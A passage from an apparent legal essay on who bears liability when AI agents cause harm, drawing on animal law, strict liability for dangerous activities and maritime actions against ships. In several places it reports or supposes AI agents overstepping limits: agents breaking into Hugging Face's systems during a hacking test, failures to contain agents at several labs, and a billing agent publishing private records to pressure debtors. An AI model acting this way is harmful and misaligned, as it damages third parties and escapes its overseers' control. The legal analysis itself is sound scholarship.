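- **Knowledge.** Teams build robots from components that no single member fully understands, and some of the software is opaque to everybody. In any case, knowing how something works does not make you responsible for it. Scientists have mapped the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, without becoming answerable for what it does.
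- **Control.** People could control animals far more than they do. In a famous demonstration, the neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The law does not make farmers do this, Danaher suggests, mainly because it would be cruel.

On knowledge, Danaher has clearly won. No programmer wrote the instruction that sent OpenAI's agents after Hugging Face.

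Danaher does not say so, but his point about control suggests that a court could reasonably expect much tighter control of an AI agent that cannot suffer than of a bull. If cattle have no off switch because it would be cruel, the owner of such an agent does not have that excuse. Danaher thinks that behaviour is the best evidence of whether a machine can suffer, so owners might one day have the excuse. Either way, comparing AI agents to animals does not have to mean giving their owners the same latitude.

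The point about breeding is the weakest of the three. Breeders do shape dogs, but they cannot alter every living Alsatian overnight, whereas a developer can do this with a model it runs on its own servers. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the law on animals leaves out the developer, but that law may still help in deciding the user's liability.

### Whether one copy's misbehaviour warns every user

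Suppose a law firm in Cardiff and a dental practice in Leeds use the same AI agent to chase unpaid bills. In March, the Cardiff copy puts pressure on a client by posting the client's private letters online. In June, the Leeds copy does the same with a patient's records, having never misbehaved before. If the law treats the agent like an animal, a court would have to decide whether the dentists already knew that theirs was dangerous.

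If two AI agents were treated like dogs, harm caused by one would not show that the other's keeper knew it was dangerous, since a bite in Cardiff is little evidence about a different dog in Leeds. But English courts do not always require a record of the individual animal's behaviour. In *Welsh v Stokes and Another* (2007), a trainee was seriously injured when a placid horse reared and fell on her, though it had never reared before. The Court of Appeal held that the stable had the necessary knowledge because it knew that horses in general rear in such situations.

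That reasoning is much stronger for copies of a model. The agents in Cardiff and Leeds run on identical weights, while two horses share only a species, so what one agent does is good evidence of what the other would do in the same situation. But their situations may differ. If the Cardiff lawyers had told their agent to get the money by any means necessary, the incident would be better evidence about the lawyers than about the model.

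*Court of Appeal provides welcome confirmation on the Animals Act 1971* (Jeffs) reports a 2021 English case about a horse called Tommy that refused to move and then reared. The court required the keeper to have some knowledge that a horse may behave that way in those particular circumstances. The Mishnah has a similar rule for oxen. An ox known to gore other oxen is not treated as known to gore people, and an ox known to gore on the Sabbath, when it is idle, counts as a first-time gorer on a weekday. By the same reasoning, a report that the agent publishes private documents when people refuse to pay would warn the Leeds dentists that it might publish medical records, but a report that it sometimes deletes files would not.

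It is less clear how common the behaviour has to be. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), a horse bolted after its rider switched to a bridle without a bit. Such a reaction occurs in fewer than 1% of horses, and two of the three judges doubted that anything so rare could be a characteristic. If the billing agent misbehaves with one bill in 10,000, it is a hundred times below that threshold. But a practice that handles 20 bills a day handles 7,300 a year, and its chance of at least one incident in a year is

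1 − 0.9999^7,300 ≈ 52%

If 10,000 businesses use the agent at that rate, the developer can expect 7,300 incidents a year. An incident that looks like a freak accident in Leeds is routine for the developer, so a sensible rule would count incidents over a year's use and ignore the percentage of tasks that go wrong.

The Animals Act requires the keeper to have actual knowledge, and Lord Scott, who dissented in *Mirvahedy*, pointed out that this favours keepers who know nothing about animals over experienced ones. Applied to software, it would favour a dental practice that never opened the developer's emails. The American test avoids this because it requires only that the owner had reason to know. An email from the developer describing the Cardiff incident would count even if nobody read it.

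Only the developer sees the reports from every copy, and a Talmudic case about a borrowed ox suggests how the law could take that into account. Somebody borrows an ox believing it is harmless, but it turns out to be a known gorer. If it gores, the owner and the borrower each pay half the damage. The rabbis ask why the borrower should pay anything, since they could object that they had borrowed an ox and not a lion. The rabbis conclude that the borrower must have noticed that the ox gored but not known that it had a formal record. On this approach, the Leeds dentists would owe nothing if they had no idea of the problem, and half if they had seen worrying signs in their own copy. The developer knew about Cardiff, so it could not claim ignorance.

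Warnings also have to expire, because developers keep changing their models. Two second-century rabbis disagreed about when an ox known to gore should count as ordinary again. Rabbi Yehuda thought three days without goring were enough, while Rabbi Meir wanted to see children stroke the ox without being gored. Rabbi Meir's test is better for software. A new version may have a clean record only because the situation that caused the trouble has not come up again, and the developer can recreate that situation thousands of times before telling users that the warning no longer applies.

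Whether agents count as one animal or several also affects what a single company is taken to know. The Animals Act treats a keeper as knowing whatever an employee learned while in charge of the animal. If OpenAI's agents were separate animals, what one of its teams saw in May would concern a different animal from those that attacked Hugging Face in July. If agents running on the same model were one animal, the company would be treated as having known about the behaviour since May.

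### Tendencies that somebody built in

The law makes an animal's keeper liable partly because there is nobody else to hold liable. Nobody made the Henleys' horse or could have made a version of it that did not bolt. An AI agent's tendencies come largely from decisions about training, so a rule that makes only the keeper liable puts the cost on someone who cannot change those tendencies.

This weakens the developer's incentive to prevent incidents. If an incident involving the bill-chasing agent costs £100 on average, the 10,000 businesses together pay out £730,000 a year. If the developer could halve the rate by spending £300,000 on further training, the businesses would save £365,000 in the first year alone. But each would save only £36.50, so none of them would pay for the training. The developer would gain nothing unless customers chose its software for the lower rate, and few dentists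 compare the misconduct rates of billing software. If the developer had to reimburse its customers, it would do the training.

Training also makes it harder to define what is normal. Under section 23 of the American *Restatement*, a tame animal's dangerous tendency has to be abnormal for its category. If every copy of a model has the same flaw, the flaw is normal for that model, so the developer could in effect escape the rule. Comparing the agent with rival products would help only if the rivals didn't share the flaw, and OpenAI was not the only company whose models broke into real systems during testing. The majority's reading in *Mirvahedy* handles this better, because a keeper can be liable for behaviour that is normal in the circumstances.

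Users also shape their agents. The Cardiff lawyers wrote instructions, granted access to private letters and decided that nobody would check what the agent posted, much as a dog's owner chooses how to train it and where to let it off the lead. A workable rule could make the user liable to the victim as the keeper, and let the user recover from the developer when the harm came from a tendency the developer had built in. This arrangement falls short when the keeper is anonymous, as in Shambaugh's case. The victim then needs a direct claim against the developer, but no legal system's rules on animals provide one against a dog's breeder.

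## Unusually dangerous activities

Anyone who chooses to do something exceptionally risky, such as a quarry owner who uses dynamite, can be liable under the law on unusually dangerous activities. The law on animals does not cover companies that develop AI models, but on some arguments they can be liable under this one.

The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired competent engineers and contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors found disused mine shafts on the site and did not seal them properly. In December 1860, when the reservoir was partly full, water burst into the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Fletcher won, although Rylands had not been careless and people are not normally liable for the mistakes of independent contractors. Justice Blackburn, who drew on the old law about straying cattle, held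 that people who bring onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at their peril. The House of Lords agreed, and Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean out of the ordinary.

English judges have since narrowed the rule. In 1947 the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. In 2003 it limited the rule to exceptional dangers and excluded claims for personal injury. The rule now covers only damage to neighbouring land, so it does not help Hugging Face, Shambaugh or Fowler.

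### Balloons and tank cars

American courts took the idea further. Under section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute published in 1977, a judge weighs six factors to decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". If it is, whoever carries it on is strictly liable. The factors in favour are:

1. The activity creates a high risk of some harm to people, land or movable property.
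2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not common.
5. The activity is unsuited to the place.
6. The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

Judge Richard Posner thought *Guille v Swan* (1822) was the best illustration of an unusually dangerous activity. Guille went up in a balloon and came down in Swan's vegetable garden in New York. He called for help, and more than 200 people broke through the fences and trampled the crops. The balloon did about $15 of damage, but Guille had to pay for the crowd's damage too, $90 in all. No amount of care would have let him choose where to land, ballooning was rare, and a crowded city was a bad place for it.

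Posner was deciding *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). Cyanamid, a chemical company, had filled a leased railway tank car with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is flammable, toxic and possibly carcinogenic. The car leaked in a yard near Chicago, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The railway that ran the yard paid $981,022.75 for the clean-up and sued Cyanamid. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, and Posner's court reversed.

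Posner treated negligence as the normal rule, which works well when careful people can prevent the accident. Strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent, because it gives people a reason to do the activity differently, somewhere else or less often. Acrylonitrile does not corrode tank cars, so the leak probably happened because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car. Rerouting such cars around cities would not obviously help, since the railways meet in cities and longer routes on worse track might cause more accidents. The railway company therefore had to prove negligence. Posner also rejected the argument that the chemical's toxicity was enough for strict liability, because abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities".

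The *Restatement (Third)*, published in 2010, has a shorter test. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Unlike the older test, this one does not let a judge treat a common activity as abnormally dangerous when the other factors are strong enough.

### Lists and general clauses

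In Germany, where strict liability exists only by statute, parliament introduced it for railways in 1871, for cars in 1909, and later for aircraft, nuclear plants and others. The statute on genetic engineering offers the closest analogy to AI. An operator is liable, up to €85 million, for injury or property damage caused by the properties that genetic engineering gave an organism. If a modified organism does harm, the court presumes that those properties caused it. The European Parliament proposed a similar approach for AI in 2020, with strict liability for operators of AI systems on a "high-risk" list and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission did not take up the proposal. With a list, companies and insurers know in advance who is liable, but people harmed by a new technology cannot rely on strict liability until the legislature adds it.

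Other countries leave judges more room to decide which activities are dangerous. Under article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code, anyone who causes harm through an activity that is dangerous by its nature, or because of the means they use, must pay compensation unless they prove that they took every suitable measure to prevent the harm. From 2004 to 2018, Italian privacy law applied this article to anyone who caused damage by processing personal data. A legislature can therefore extend a rule on dangerous activities to software and non-physical losses.

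Under Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code, people whose activities create a heightened danger must pay for the resulting harm unless they prove force majeure or the victim's intent. In 2010 Russia's Supreme Court defined such an activity as one that is more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control it. This definition describes an AI agent better than either American test does, although the article's examples are physical, such as vehicles, high-voltage electricity and explosives.

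China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a chapter on highly dangerous activities, with a general clause followed by rules for nuclear plants, aircraft, explosives, poisons and high-speed trains. Someone who loses or abandons a highly dangerous object remains liable for the harm it causes, whereas in Roman law the owner of a bear was no longer liable once it escaped. The Chinese rule would be sensible for runaway AI agents.

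India has the strictest rule. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum gas leaked from a factory in Delhi. In *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an enterprise in a hazardous industry must compensate everyone it harms, without the exceptions that English judges allow under *Rylands*, such as an act of God or a stranger's interference. The court added that damages should grow with the size of the enterprise, so that they deter large companies too.

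A court can apply any of these rules without deciding what an AI agent is, because it only has to look at what the company was doing. The same model could therefore fall under strict liability in one use and outside it in another. French judges, by contrast, would have to decide whether software is a thing before they could identify its keeper.

### A hacking test and a travel assistant

Suppose a company tests an AI model that is good at hacking, with reduced safeguards, on computers that have some connection to other networks. A second company uses an AI agent built on the same model, with the normal safeguards, to book trains and hotels for its staff. The table applies the six factors to both cases.

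| Factor | Hacking test | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or movable property | High risk of break-ins, lower risk of physical damage | Frequent small mistakes that cost only money |
| Great harm likely | Possible, if the agents reach a hospital or a power grid | No |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed | True, but the remaining risk is small |
| Not common | Yes, only a few organisations run such tests | No |
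| Unsuited to the place | Yes, if there is a route to the internet | No |
| Danger outweighs value | Probably not, because the tests reveal dangers | No |

Running the travel assistant is clearly not an unusually dangerous activity. The only argument for strict liability is that no developer can make the assistant perfect, but that is also true of a human travel agent. The case of Fowler's eggs does not qualify either.

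The hacking test is harder to classify, mainly because of the factor about reasonable care. LawAI (2026), an American research institute, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed a serious failure to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. Failures at four well-funded organisations may mean that reasonable care is not enough, or that all four were careless. Running the test on machines with no network connection would remove most of the risk, but would make some tests less realistic. Posner would probably compare this precaution to inspecting the tank car.

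The early warnings at OpenAI would help a claimant suing the company for negligence, and so would the allegation in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it experiments. But both would weaken an argument for strict liability, because they suggest that a more careful company could have prevented the attack.

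Another obstacle is that both American tests concern harm to people or physical property. The nearest guidance on computers is *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), about a former employee who sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass to Intel's computers because the emails had neither damaged them nor stopped them from working properly. Hugging Face has a better case than Intel did because it had to rebuild machines, but most of its loss was confidential data and staff time.

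That problem extends beyond Hugging Face. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits suing five AI developers list other incidents, none of them a physical harm: AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

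Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles away frightened the mother mink on a farm in Washington state, and they killed their young. The farmer's strict liability claim failed because blasting is considered abnormally dangerous for its debris and shock waves, not the fright it causes animals. Similarly, if an AI agent in a hacking test published a libel, the victim would probably have to prove fault, even if the hacking was abnormally dangerous.

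A judge could find the hacking test abnormally dangerous under the older legal standard, though that would be a bold decision. Under the newer standard, the claimant would need to show a highly significant risk of physical harm. That might be possible for agents that could reach a hospital's equipment, but it would be difficult in most cases.

### The case for strict liability

Citing the Hugging Face breach, Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability. AI models are getting better at breaking into computers, and their safeguards will always be imperfect because the systems are complex and people can type anything into them. They will therefore always pose some risk to digital infrastructure, just as dynamite remains dangerous however carefully people handle it. Strict liability would spare judges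 and juries from having to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires, and it would prevent AI companies from passing their costs on to the public.

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, concedes that the doctrine has traditionally concerned physical harm, and expects courts to extend it first to cyberattacks that cause injuries. The argument is weaker on unavoidable risk, because the *Restatement (Third)* requires that risk to be highly significant. Cars also create risks that careful drivers cannot eliminate.

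Like Shavell, the law professor Gabriel Weil, who has made the most detailed case, starts from what negligence leaves out. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, checking whether they followed the usual safety practices but not whether they should have released the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a developer could follow every usual practice and still release something very dangerous.

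Strict liability would make the developer weigh that decision itself, using what it knows about its own model. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that this matters most for people who are not the developer's customers. A dissatisfied customer can switch to another company, but Hugging Face did not have that option because it was not buying anything from OpenAI's agents.

Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because of the computing power it needs, but acknowledges that a court applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not call it abnormally dangerous. Calling any software abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation.

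Weil also proposes punitive damages to account for the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for. Courts would add them when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a company could pay at most $10 billion, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. An extra $10 billion in each near-miss case would then make developers bear the whole expected cost. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, each judgment would have to be $1 trillion, which no company could pay.

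American constitutional law is a large obstacle to the proposal. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, the punitive award would normally have to stay below $50 million, even if a court found that the breach could have been far worse.

Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, wants strict liability for now. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that Lior compares AI to owning a tiger. Lior expects the law to return to negligence once developers have found AI's equivalent of seat belts and airbags. Renee Henson gives a related reason for strict liability in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*: AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do.

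Aviation fits Lior's prediction better than cars do. In 1938 the American Law Institute classed flying as ultrahazardous, and as aircraft became safer, most American courts came to require proof of negligence for damage on the ground. With cars, a Georgia court refused in 1907 to class them with ferocious animals, saying that the danger lay in the ferocity of their drivers. American law has mostly required proof that a driver was negligent ever since, while Germany still makes a car's keeper strictly liable more than a century later.

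### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan shares Herbosch's concern about benefits that developers cannot charge for. For example, people may ask an AI model about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far too often, and everyone else will lose useful information. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the information was unjustified. Weil suggests subsidising AI that benefits the public in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing that particular question.

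Supporters of strict liability could limit it to dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan has several objections to this:

- **Sellers.** American courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them. Selling a gun is not abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from misuse.
- **Common usage.** Dangerous abilities will spread. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.
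- **Drawing the line.** Attacking a power grid unaided is more dangerous than finding flaws in complex code, which is more dangerous than finding them in simple code. A court could only draw the line by weighing risks and benefits, as it would in a negligence case.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives when a company could not afford to pay for a disaster. In the article's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three sets of safety measures to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe. The table's last two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming the company cannot lose more than it owns.

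| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to a strictly liable company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Under strict liability, the company picks the basic measures, though the comprehensive ones would be by far the best for society. Under negligence, if the court accepts the advanced measures as reasonable care, the company pays $50 million and faces no further liability, so it prefers them to the basic ones, which would cost it $60 million. Ramakrishnan is right that this is an improvement.

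But a court that followed Learned Hand's formula would require the comprehensive measures, because spending another $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. A company would then have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would be cheaper to take only the basic measures and risk bankruptcy. So negligence helps in this example only if the court requires less care than would be best for society. Neither rule solves the problem without compulsory insurance or regulation, and Ramakrishnan calls for regulation that applies before harm occurs.

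Weil claims that courts never question the activity itself. In response, Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, under which a drug company is negligent if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A developer could likewise be negligent for releasing a model. This is a fair answer for an extremely dangerous model. But hardly any AI model would meet such a high standard, and Weil's worry remains for a model that is useful and moderately dangerous.

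Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law needs changes. In Ramakrishnan's view, courts should extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model does something, such as defrauding a customer, that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. When a model obviously malfunctions, the jury should be able to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful, which would bring American law quite close to article 2050 of the Italian code.

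Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, published in the *Boston College Law Review*, opposes strict liability for all AI harms. Henderson argues that AI activities, which range from treadmills with AI to demolition robots, differ too much for one rule, and that no theory of tort law justifies one system for AI and another for everything else. Like Herbosch, Henderson expects negligence and product liability to be adequate, and adds that legislatures can write specific statutes for potential catastrophes, while insurance covers harms that don't result from a legal wrong. The difference between treadmills and demolition robots is a good argument against a single rule for all AI, but not against the six factors, which exist to distinguish such activities.

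Most of Ramakrishnan's objections also concern released models. When OpenAI tested its own agents, it was like a quarry owner using dynamite rather than a shop selling it. No customer misused the model, and no member of the public lost a useful answer. An internal hacking test is therefore the best candidate for strict liability, and the travel assistant is among the worst.

### Writing the rule into a statute

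Legislatures could avoid the doctrinal obstacles by declaring some AI activities abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would do this for the development, training and release of frontier models. It covers developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, and exempts independent businesses that only use the models. A developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously, or make its customers reimburse it.

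The bill applies only to catastrophes, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would probably not count. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill with similar thresholds that would instead protect developers from liability for such harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

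Neither American test for dangerous activities mentions autonomy, so it matters only indirectly, when it makes a risk harder to control. Dynamite is dangerous without any autonomy, and a hacking tool that waits for a person's approval at each step could be more dangerous than an assistant that books hotels unsupervised. German traffic law gives autonomy slightly more weight. The keeper of a car is liable for deaths and injuries from one accident up to €5 million, or up to €10 million if an automated driving function caused it.

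Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, bases liability on the AI's conduct instead of the danger of the activity. It would make a model's developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Under such a law, Shambaugh might have a claim against the developer of the model behind MJ Rathbun, even without learning who ran the agent. But the developer could argue that anyone who lets an agent act unsupervised on strangers' projects and does not read what it publishes can foresee such conduct.

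## Ships sued in their own name

Maritime law dealt with the problem of owners nobody can find long before the Rhode Island bill. Ships do harm far from home, and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, so the victim can sue the ship itself. Lawyers call this an action in rem, Latin for "against a thing", and call an ordinary lawsuit against a person an action in personam. Several writers have suggested that courts could treat AI agents the same way as ships.

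### From collision to auction

Suppose the *Marigold*, a cargo ship owned by a company in Panama, runs into a trawler off Harwich and sinks it, and the trawler's owner sues in England.

1. The trawler's owner acquires a maritime lien over the *Marigold* at the moment of the collision. A lien is a right to payment out of a particular piece of property. This one needs no registration, and it survives a sale of the ship to somebody who has never heard of the trawler.
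2. When the *Marigold* next puts in at an English port, the trawler's owner gets a warrant, and a court officer arrests the ship by fixing a notice to it. The ship may not leave.
3. The company in Panama now has a choice. If it comes to court, it can free the ship by providing security, usually a guarantee from its insurer, and the security takes the ship's place. It then has to answer the claim with everything it owns. If it stays away, it stands to lose only the ship.
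4. If nobody defends the ship and the claim is good, the court sells it. The buyer takes it free of all earlier claims.
5. The court divides the price among the creditors in a fixed order.

If the *Marigold* sells for £2 million, the first £100,000 covers the costs of the arrest and the sale. The crew's unpaid wages of £300,000 and the £900,000 claim for the trawler come next, because both carry maritime liens. A bank with a £1.5 million mortgage gets the remaining £700,000, and the company that supplied the fuel gets nothing.

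Most cases end at the third step. A ship under arrest earns nothing and runs up port charges, so the owner usually turns up within days. Arrest is mainly a way of bringing an absent owner to court.

### The guilty ship

American judges explained the procedure by treating the ship as the wrongdoer. In 1822 a US warship captured a Spanish privateer whose crew had plundered two merchant vessels. The privateer's lawyers argued that the government could not confiscate the ship until a court had convicted somebody. In *The Palmyra* (1827), Justice Joseph Story of the U.S. Supreme Court replied that in such cases the thing is "primarily considered as the offender", so no conviction was necessary. But the judges were divided on the facts, so the lower court's decision to release the ship stood and the owners got it back.

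In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), however, the U.S. Supreme Court condemned a brig for its captain's conduct, even though the government admitted that the owners had neither planned nor authorised it. The brig left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage under Joseph Nunez. He forgot to wind the ship's chronometer, so he fired a blank at a passing vessel and asked its crew for the time. After that he kept stopping ships for reasons nobody could establish, and he made one Portuguese captain pay $20 for the shot Nunez had just fired at him.

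Story, who also wrote this judgment, gave the practical reason that seizing the ship was the only adequate way to suppress such offences or to ensure that victims had something to claim against. He also quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who had accepted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but thought that the crew animated the ship, which acted and spoke through its master. The ship's owners also owned the cargo, but they got it back because they were innocent and the statute mentioned only the vessel.

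In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued instead that the rule came from an ancient habit of taking revenge on things. He linked it to the Roman practice of handing over an animal that had caused harm, and to the English deodand, under which the Crown took any object, such as a cart, that had moved and killed somebody. He called a ship "the most living of inanimate things" and thought the habit lasted longest with ships for that reason. Holmes knew that Marshall and Story did not believe ships were alive. He argued that a rule can outlive the belief that produced it, and that judges will then find a sensible new purpose for it.

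That ancestry is doubtful. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that no deodand was due for a death on the high seas, where one would expect to find deodands if the ship cases grew out of them. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, by which time juries were imposing them on locomotives. The idea behind them survived in American forfeiture law. In 1974 the Supreme Court relied on deodands and the *Malek Adhel* when it let Puerto Rico keep a yacht on which the authorities had found marijuana, although the company that had leased it out knew nothing about the drugs. In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal civil forfeitures.

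The *Malek Adhel* is the closest old case to an AI agent that misbehaves without instructions. The owners set an ordinary goal, and the captain, Nunez, chose the steps. But Marshall's reasoning depends on a human wrongdoer, and the judges attributed Nunez's wrong to the brig. When an AI agent does harm, there may be no human wrongdoer, so suing the agent still requires deciding when software has done wrong, the same difficulty that arises in vicarious liability.

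### Two accidents in New York

The theory changes the result only when the ship is liable and the owner would not otherwise be. New York law created two such situations by requiring foreign ships to take a licensed local pilot.

In July 1863 the British steamship *China* was leaving New York under one of these pilots when his gross mistake caused it to sink the brig *Kentucky*. The *China*'s owners argued that they should not pay for a man they had been forced to take. In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court held the ship liable. The liability came from the lien that maritime law attached to the ship at the moment of the collision, not from the rule that employers answer for their servants.

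In December 1892 the French liner *La Bretagne* set off for Le Havre, also under a compulsory pilot, and hit a pier, doing more than $13,000 of damage. The pilot alone was at fault. This time the pier's owner sued the shipping company. In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a shipowner is not liable at common law for the fault of a pilot it was forced to take. The pier's owner could not sue the ship either, because maritime courts dealt only with damage on water, and a pier counted as land. In 1948 Congress allowed maritime courts to hear claims for damage that ships cause on land.

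A modern equivalent would be a hospital whose regulator requires it to use a particular AI agent for booking operations. If the agent went wrong, the hospital could say, like the French company, that it had no choice. Under the reasoning in *The China*, a victim could still claim against any money held in the agent's name. The victim could also do so if a business lent its agent to a contractor who misused it, because the Supreme Court regarded the ship as the wrongdoer no matter who lawfully possessed it. The theory would probably not cover an agent that a stranger hijacked with hidden instructions, because the stranger would not possess it lawfully.

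English judges took the opposite view, that a ship is liable only if its owner is. Most seafaring countries then made owners liable for the faults of compulsory pilots. A 1910 convention on collisions provides for this, and Britain abolished the owner's defence by statute in 1913. This removed the need to treat the ship itself as at fault.

### Taking down the scaffolding

The House of Lords rejected the theory altogether in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998). The ship was carrying artillery shells from Sweden to India in 1987 when a fire broke out in a hold. The Indian government, which had bought the shells, sued the shipping company in Cochin over the missing shells and won a few thousand pounds. It then sued in England for about £2.6 million, arguing that the heat had ruined the rest.

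An English statute prevents someone who has won a case abroad from suing again on the same claim between the same parties. India argued that the parties were different because its first suit was against a company and its second was against a ship. Lord Steyn, with whom the other judges agreed, held that the owner is a party to an action in rem (a suit against the ship) as soon as the court has jurisdiction. He compared the idea of the ship as a defendant to scaffolding, which is useful during construction but afterwards only hides the building.

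The facts support his argument. India had served its papers on another of the company's ships, as English law has allowed since the 1950s. Seizing a sister ship makes sense if the aim is to put pressure on the owner, but not if the first ship is being treated as the guilty party.

His reasoning is weakest on the maritime lien. Somebody who buys the *Marigold* after the collision may lose it to pay for the damage to the trawler, even though they had no part in the accident and owe the trawler's owner nothing. Australian federal judges declined to follow *The Indian Grace* in 2006. But the lien can be explained without treating the ship as a wrongdoer, because the buyer is in a similar position to someone who buys a house with a mortgage on it.

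In France and Germany, which do not use this fiction, a claimant sues the debtor and asks a judge to hold the ship as security in the meantime. A claimant owed money for collision damage or crew wages has a special right over the ship, which also binds a new owner for a limited time. In 2013 Germany made it easier to arrest a ship by no longer requiring claimants to show that they might otherwise be unable to collect. A 1952 international convention lists the claims for which a claimant may arrest a ship, and countries from both traditions apply it.

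### The limit on what an owner pays

The law also caps shipowners' total liability for an accident, a privilege few other defendants have. Under the main international convention, as amended in 2012, the cap rises with the ship's size. For property damage, it is 1.51 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit based on several currencies) for a ship of up to 2,000 tons, plus 604 units for each further ton up to 30,000.

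Suppose the *Marigold* measures 10,000 tons and, on a worse day, wrecks part of a wind farm and two fishing boats, causing losses of 20 million units. The cap is

1,510,000 + (8,000 × 604) = 6,342,000

or roughly $9 million. The victims share it in proportion, so each recovers about 32% of what they lost. A fisherman with a boat worth 500,000 units gets about 158,500. There is a separate and higher cap for deaths and injuries.

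Owners lose this protection if they personally meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly knowing that it would probably happen. This is very hard to prove, and an employee's recklessness is not enough.

The United States uses an older rule, from 1851, which caps the owner's liability at the value of the ship after the accident, plus the money due for the voyage, unless the owner knew of the fault that caused the accident. After the *Titanic* sank, little was left except lifeboats, so its owners could ask an American court to limit their liability to about $92,000.

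A liability cap makes a risky business easier to insure, and legislators may want one for AI agents. The American formula would be a bad choice because, like the Roman rule on dead animals, it would reward owners for deleting an agent that had caused harm. The international formula, based on tonnage, works tolerably for ships because bigger ships tend to do more damage. A model's size is a poor guide to the harm one agent can do, so a closer equivalent of tonnage would be the amount the agent may spend or the number of other people's accounts it can reach.

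### Ships without crews

Ships are themselves becoming autonomous. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, from ships whose crew have automated help to ships that make their own decisions. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, places the *Mayflower*, a research vessel, in the top category. It crossed the Atlantic in 2022 with nobody aboard, using software that applied the collision regulations. (It had some trouble on the way.)

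An officer can arrest an autonomous ship like any other, because it can be held in port whoever or whatever was steering. But a claimant in a collision case has to prove that somebody was careless, and Carey questions whether that still makes sense when nobody was navigating. Carey suggests that strict liability is the logical solution but would be difficult to introduce. The paper draws partly on the work of the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer, who points out that software may teach itself something its designer never intended.

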